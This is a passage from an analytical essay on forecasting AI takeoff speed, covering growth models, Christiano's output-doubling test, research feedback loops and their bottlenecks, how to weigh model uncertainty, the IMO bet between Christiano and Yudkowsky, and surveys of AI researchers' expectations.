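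His shocks are continuous noise, like the movement of a speck of dust in water, so output fluctuates but never jumps. The model can represent a history with a few enormous inventions only as a long run of lucky shocks.

Growth also may not have accelerated in the way Roodman's equation requires. Hanson has described economic history as a few separate modes of steady growth, for foragers, farmers and industry, with fairly quick transitions between them. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* treats that reading as a serious rival to steady acceleration, since estimates of output before modern times are very poor. If Hanson is right, the record contains two transitions and gives little evidence about when the next will come.

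Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt put actual jumps into growth theory in 1992. In their model, firms do research in the hope of replacing the current leader's product. Innovations arrive at random with hazard rate *h*, and each one multiplies productivity by a fixed factor *q*, so the logarithm of productivity grows by *h* × ln *q* a year on average. If *q* is 1.2 and an innovation arrives once a decade on average, average growth is about 1.8% a year, close to that of a rich country, although productivity stands still for years and then rises by 20% at once. A national economy looks much smoother because it combines thousands of industries whose steps come at different times.

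The same idea works with the feedback equation. Suppose software improves only through breakthroughs that each double it at once, and the average wait for the next one shrinks to 0.87 times its previous length after each breakthrough. The expected total of all the waits is 7.7 times the average first wait, as in the smooth version with λ = 1.2. But each wait is random, and if the hazard rate is constant during each wait, the total has a standard deviation of about twice the average first wait. The average wait for the tenth breakthrough is 29% of the average wait for the first.

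The feedback loop determines how quickly improvements follow each other, but their size depends on how research works. The loop therefore doesn't make progress smooth, and a forecaster can fully accept the models' account of acceleration and still expect jumps.

### Has world output ever failed the doubling test?

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one. He meant fast takeoff to be something that had never happened before, at any scale. AI Impacts checked this by looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long.

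It found two possible cases, both around the rise of agriculture. The clearer one is between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other most likely occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The clearer case can be seen in the economist Michael Kremer's population estimates, since world output was roughly proportional to population when nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Kremer put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 7 million in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC. It doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, but it had not doubled in the previous four thousand years, or even in the previous six thousand.

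Christiano had described his threshold as one that would break any plausible historical precedent. He then conceded that, although he had intended it to be faster than any precedent, it was probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

These cases are weak evidence, because the figures for 4000 BC are little better than guesses and lie a thousand years apart. A moderate error could remove either precedent. But they should carry some weight in a forecast about transformative AI, because they come from one of the very few times when people changed how nearly everything was produced. The Industrial Revolution, the other obvious example, passed the test.

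### Output as a measure of takeoff

Even gradual progress in AI could fail Christiano's test for slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts very small and grows quickly, it has almost no effect on total output until shortly before it dominates the economy.

One reply to the essay worked through the case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy starts when AI produces as much as humans do, since AI then goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years earlier, AI produced only about 1% as much as humans. AI alone therefore nearly doubled total output in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so this takeoff is slow by the test.

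If AI output grows faster, say tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. In the four years before that, AI adds about 12% to total output, so the takeoff is fast even though AI output follows a perfect exponential curve throughout. With perfect substitution, the result of Christiano's test depends mostly on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three a year.

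Output can also understate AI progress. World output statistics combine many goods, and AI may make only some of them cheaper. Suppose half the cost of a fixed basket of goods comes from things that AI can produce. If AI makes those things ten times cheaper, people can afford 1.8 times as many baskets. If it makes them 10,000 times cheaper, people can afford twice as many. Output is only about 10% higher in the second case, even though the things AI produces are a thousand times cheaper than in the first.

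Kokotajlo objects that output may move too late to be useful, because the point of no return could come well before growth speeds up. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he gave the example of someone watching world output, who might not have noticed anything unusual until around 1700. He thought the point of no return had already passed by then. A modern version in one of the replies had American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer would begin to suspect a new, faster kind of growth only at the end of the second doubling.

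Davidson's estimates partly support Kokotajlo's concern. Davidson separated the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. If people built AI that did what they wanted, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about ten years for companies to use it in nearly all of the economy. He gave a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some AI could overpower humanity. That leaves an 85% chance of a large economic effect beforehand, so output is a more useful warning than Kokotajlo's argument alone suggests. But a forecaster who watches only output would miss the cases where warning matters most.

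An advantage of measuring takeoff by economic output is that a doubling of the world economy is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas benchmarks can be saturated or badly chosen. Output is therefore useful for judging afterwards who was right about takeoff, but less useful for deciding when to act.

### Tasks that AI cannot do and computation it does not have

The feedback equation produces acceleration only if AI can supply everything that research needs. Suppose AI does 90% of research work almost instantly and people do the remaining 10% as fast as before. Research then goes about ten times as fast, and making the AI even faster adds almost nothing. This is a strong objection to the idea that a coding assistant could start an explosion by itself.

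A tenfold speed-up is still very large, and the limit rises as AI automates more of the tasks. Raising the automated share of the work from 98% to 99% doubles the maximum speed-up from 50-fold to 100-fold. Smooth progress in automation could therefore have its biggest effects near the end.

The remaining tasks may be those that need judgement. Anthropic has compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. This suggests that judgement is improving along with other abilities, but choosing the next step in an existing project is much easier than deciding which projects are worth starting.

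Research also needs computation for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold but the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers may be left waiting for results. How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers and experiments start out equally important, and the supply of AI researchers becomes unlimited. With an elasticity of 0.5, research input can only double. With 0.8 it can rise 16-fold, and with 1 or more there is no limit. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of AI companies, but they could not rule out either a tight bottleneck or none at all.

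People who expect an explosion reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments, and that better researchers would waste fewer of them. These replies are reasonable if small experiments are informative, but less so if new methods have to be tested near the largest scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' work on the transformer suggests.

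That work raises a problem for final training runs as well. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, better algorithms may be of little use without more computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals computation multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or the amount of computation, whichever is smaller. Once the algorithms are good enough for the available computation, improving them further doesn't raise capability. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected computation to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for ones that suit a fixed stock of chips. If computation stopped growing, millions of AI researchers might find some.

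Growth is also limited when AI makes progress on only some parts of the problem. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps that each take half the computation. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely, since AI is better at problems whose solutions are easy to check. A series of them would look quite uneven from outside, even though every equation in the model is smooth.

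AI could also speed up research without speeding up the economy. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, and these may be narrower than the abilities most employers want. AI might then improve very quickly at coding and mathematics and much more slowly at everything else, at least until some narrow advance, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, spread to other work.

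### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

AI that does only part of the research already speeds up progress, so feedback can begin before full automation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the process would sustain itself if the product of three numbers exceeded 1: the ratio λ/β, the percentage by which research input rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If the product is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

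They measure capability with Epoch's index, treating each point as a fixed proportional gain. From past models, they estimate the response of capability to software at about 6.5. With λ/β at 1, the loop sustains itself if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three numbers roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true product may be lower. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to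 sustain an acceleration.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year and research input threefold, λ/β is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the 9% estimate would be enough. If efficiency has risen only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 18%. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computation going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research input may now be growing more than threefold a year. That would lower λ/β unless software progress has sped up to match.

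The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the effect has probably been growing. If half of the proportional gain came in the last five points, the gain over those points was about 14% per point, just short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their calculation leaves out the revenue from more capable AI, which pays for the chips and data that improve AI further. A fuller version of the model adds the strengths of these economic loops to that of the research loop, and progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. If the research loop's strength were 0.56, the economic loops would have to add more than 0.44. That could happen even if AI never automated research completely, but the acceleration would be much slower than one driven by software, since companies need years to build power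 stations and chip factories. Local opposition could cause further delays. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

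## How much confidence the models justify

The growth models and the historical record are both compatible with a fast takeoff, and much of the dispute is about how likely one is. In the February 2022 comments, Christiano's critic thought he was too confident in his own model. Christiano asked which level of confidence they objected to. He put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his test of world output, at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes at 10–20%.

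Christiano doubted that this counted as confident, because he gave similar probabilities to several other strange futures. Explosive growth might never come, or it might come when AI had automated only a moderate amount of mental work. A single dominant power might also halt growth before the economy doubled in four years. Mutually exclusive futures cannot all get high probabilities, so giving four of them 15% each would leave only 40% for everything else.

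This is a good answer to the charge that he dismisses a fast takeoff, since most governments would prepare for a disaster that had a 30% chance of happening. It is a weaker answer on new technologies and small groups, because the other 70% includes slow takeoffs with an enormous jump in AI, which is the kind of scenario the critic had in mind. His arguments for continuity also sound more confident than a 30% chance of fast takeoff would suggest, though the two are consistent if he thinks the arguments might be wrong.

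### Doubting the model itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for this kind of doubt. A calculation of risk gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the calculation is sound. Let *X* be the event and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a growth model puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 5%. A forecaster thinks the model is 70% likely to be right, and would put the chance at 40% if it were wrong. Their overall probability is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 15.5%. The possibility that the model is wrong contributes 12 of those 15.5 points. Refining the model until its estimate fell from 5% to 1% would only lower the total to 12.7%.

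Ord and colleagues wrote about catastrophes with tiny probabilities, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed report would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the real risk is about one in a million. They add that this correction hardly matters when the report's figure is moderately high, because it might only turn 10% into 10.001%. But that assumes an argument about as reliable as careful physics. Models of takeoff deserve much less trust, so accounting for the chance that they are wrong can change even a moderate probability a lot.

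The rule does not supply its two most important inputs, which are how much to trust the model and the probability if the model is wrong. The table varies both while holding the model's own probability at 5%.

| Trust in the model | Total if the chance is 10% when the model is wrong | Total if it is 40% | Total if it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| 70% | 6.5% | 15.5% | 24.5% |
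| 50% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |

Ord and colleagues suggest judging how far to trust an argument by assessing its background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations separately. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory, but their model neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A takeoff model could fail similarly if its equations were sound for language models but left out a new kind of AI.

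The probability if the model is wrong is even harder to estimate, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A collider at Brookhaven relied for five years on a safety argument that treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. They repaired the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. Similarly, a fast takeoff doesn't follow if Christiano's model is wrong, because AI progress might stall instead.

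Agreement between models justifies more confidence when their errors are independent. Several of the growth models assume that automation rises smoothly with effective compute. They could all be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The rule also doesn't justify raising every published probability. Christiano's 30% may already include his doubts about his model. For example, he would arrive at 30% if his model gave a fast takeoff a 10% chance, he thought the model was two-thirds likely to be right, and he thought a fast takeoff was 70% likely if it was wrong. In that case, applying the rule to the 30% would count the same doubt twice.

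### A dispute over the shape of a curve

A model's structure can matter more than its data. In June 2025 the blogger titotal made this criticism of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. One part of that model extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

On such a curve, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes five months, that happens after 50 months, whatever the starting horizon. An AI that starts with a horizon of one hour reaches a working month (167 hours) after 27 months. An AI that starts at one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, reaches it after 43 months. The lower start therefore adds 16 months, whereas with steady doublings every five months it would add nearly five years. Choosing the accelerating curve thus determines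 much of the forecast before the forecaster considers what current AI can do.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms but defended the assumption of acceleration. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have no upper limit on its time horizon. If such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential curve. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. With 5%, the horizon in the example would become infinite after 100 months instead of 50.

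Repeated runs with different inputs wouldn't reveal this problem if they all used the same curve. A forecaster has to compare different curves and decide how much to trust each, which again requires the rule above. The data may not help much, since a few years of noisy measurements can fit both a steady exponential and a gently accelerating one.

Takeoff models rarely get such detailed scrutiny. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, examines two other influential models, Davidson's and a 2020 model by Cotra. It reports that nobody has systematically replicated either model or tried to break it. Cotra's model compares the computation available for training AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. Those estimates vary by orders of magnitude, and modest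 changes in them can move Cotra's dates by decades.

### Testing forecasts on past technologies

Trend forecasts are easier to test because the past contains many trends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they went back to past dates, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

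Their basic model is a random walk with a trend. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If *m* is the number of past changes used and *τ* is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is:

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The unit is the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, squared. The *τ* inside the brackets comes from new shocks. The *τ*²/*m* comes from having estimated the trend wrongly, an error that grows with every year of extrapolation. The first factor allows for having to estimate the size of the fluctuations too. Taking the square root gives a typical error:

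| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 15 past changes | 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 14 | 7.4 | 6.0 |

If a cost usually strays from its trend by 10% a year, a ten-year forecast based on five past changes will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.2. Two-thirds of the squared error comes from not knowing the trend. This matters for AI because many forecasts extrapolate trends that are only two or three years old.

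The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, which raises the factor of 2.2 to about 3. Farmer and Lafond could match these errors by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. But the carry-over had to be stronger than the individual records suggested, and they couldn't establish that the model was correctly specified. They also found that technologies with faster progress had larger fluctuations. If AI follows that pattern, its fast progress is a reason for wider error bars.

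The results are still encouraging for people who extrapolate trends. A very simple method gave useful forecasts, with errors of a predictable size, for products as different as milk and computer memory. However, Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using their full records, and a forecaster at the time would not have known which costs would keep falling. They left out 13 others, including nuclear power, whose cost rose.

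The study's implications for jumps are less clear. Some of the trends broke, and the measured errors include those breaks. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than their model predicts. However, the model draws its shocks from a normal distribution, which makes a shock ten times the usual size practically impossible. The 53 records add up to only about 1,000 years of data. If a technology made an enormous jump once every 1,000 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of finding none in a sample of that size. The records also begin once a product has a price, so they would miss a technology that was far better than its predecessors from the start, as nuclear weapons were.

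Comparing two forecasting methods may not expose their errors either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests a method that predicts cost from the total amount produced instead of from the date. In the vast majority of cases, both methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### The mathematics olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions they disagreed on and could soon check. In November 2021 they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would perform well enough to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, by a definition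 he set in advance.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question later resolved as "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

Yudkowsky had given an AI reaching gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky won one bit of credit, the base-2 logarithm of 16/8. Had no AI reached gold, Christiano would have won only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for that outcome, 92% and 84%, were so close. Someone who had trusted the two equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Going from even odds to ten to one would take 3.3 bits, or more than three such wins. Christiano endorsed this method in general but said it would be reasonable to update much less here, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

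Before the result, Christiano had also said that a gold medal would perhaps move him from a 30% to a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, and from 25% to 40% for transformative AI by 2040. He thought it would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on gradual scaling. Going from 30% to 50% is a large update from a school contest, because it means treating the result as 2.3 times as likely in worlds with a hard takeoff as in other worlds.

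But he also warned that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the work had little economic value. He thought other questions would be better tests, but he and Yudkowsky couldn't find one they disagreed on.

The caveat seems right, and the bet may be even weaker evidence about jumps than he allowed. It was about a date, and a forecaster can get a date badly wrong when progress is smooth but faster than expected. Christiano's estimate four years before the gold result was too low, but there was at least one visible step toward gold the year before it, when Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad.

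Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were poor evidence of new abilities. The American team's coach rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, with 25 being medium and 50 "brutal". The five problems that the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. In 2024 AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40, and in May a Google model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. Epoch did see progress in reliability, because each model could submit only one answer and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

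Epoch's conclusion is compatible with a real defeat for Christiano. Epoch compares the medals with what people knew in June 2025, and by then most of the surprise had already happened. AI had improved at mathematics much faster than Christiano expected in 2021.

### Forecasting a year ahead

A single bet is limited evidence, but larger records now exist for short forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of the publication, predicted AI progress over 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores are the best available after OpenAI announced o3.

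| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

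These forecasts were good for two of the benchmarks and reasonable for most of the others. Revenue was the worst miss, partly because the starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but even threefold growth from there would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. So people who expected unusually fast progress could still underestimate AI's effects outside the benchmarks.

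Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later were about equally good at forecasting a year of benchmark results. Their fairly accurate forecasts therefore did little to settle which group had the better view of the long run. The survey also doesn't show that anyone can predict the next decade, over which errors in the estimated trend can build up.

### What AI researchers expect

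Surveys of researchers include much longer-range forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. 15% of those invited took part. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

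A single date quoted from the survey by Grace and colleagues leaves out decades of uncertainty, because the answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. When people were asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, their answer was 17 years away, but asking them for the chance by certain years implied 34 years.

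Some of the predicted timelines already look far too long. The researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals. About three years later, OpenAI's chief scientist described his company's results on open mathematical problems as groundbreaking.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically after machines could do every task better than people. Their median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within 30. They also rated the argument that feedback from AI into research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, and the median respondent thought it about as likely to be right as wrong. These questions concern the speed of progress rather than jumps, and they leave out any takeoff that happens before machines surpass people at every task.

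The answers about acceleration had hardly changed since 2016, although AI had changed enormously and the expected date of human-level machines had moved by 13 years in the last year alone. Perhaps nothing in those years tested the researchers' views on takeoff. Many of them may also have had no settled view and given round numbers.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have kept moving earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for artificial general intelligence, as the site defines it, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Such a long run in one direction suggests that forecasters may have reacted too slowly to the evidence, though it could also reflect a series of real surprises. The review cites the shared trend across surveys, markets and computational models as some reassurance. But the people behind them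 watch the same AI releases and read one another's forecasts, so their errors are probably related, much like those of the two methods for predicting costs.

Subject experts and people with excellent forecasting records still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The average of those two figures, about 55%, does not represent either group's view.
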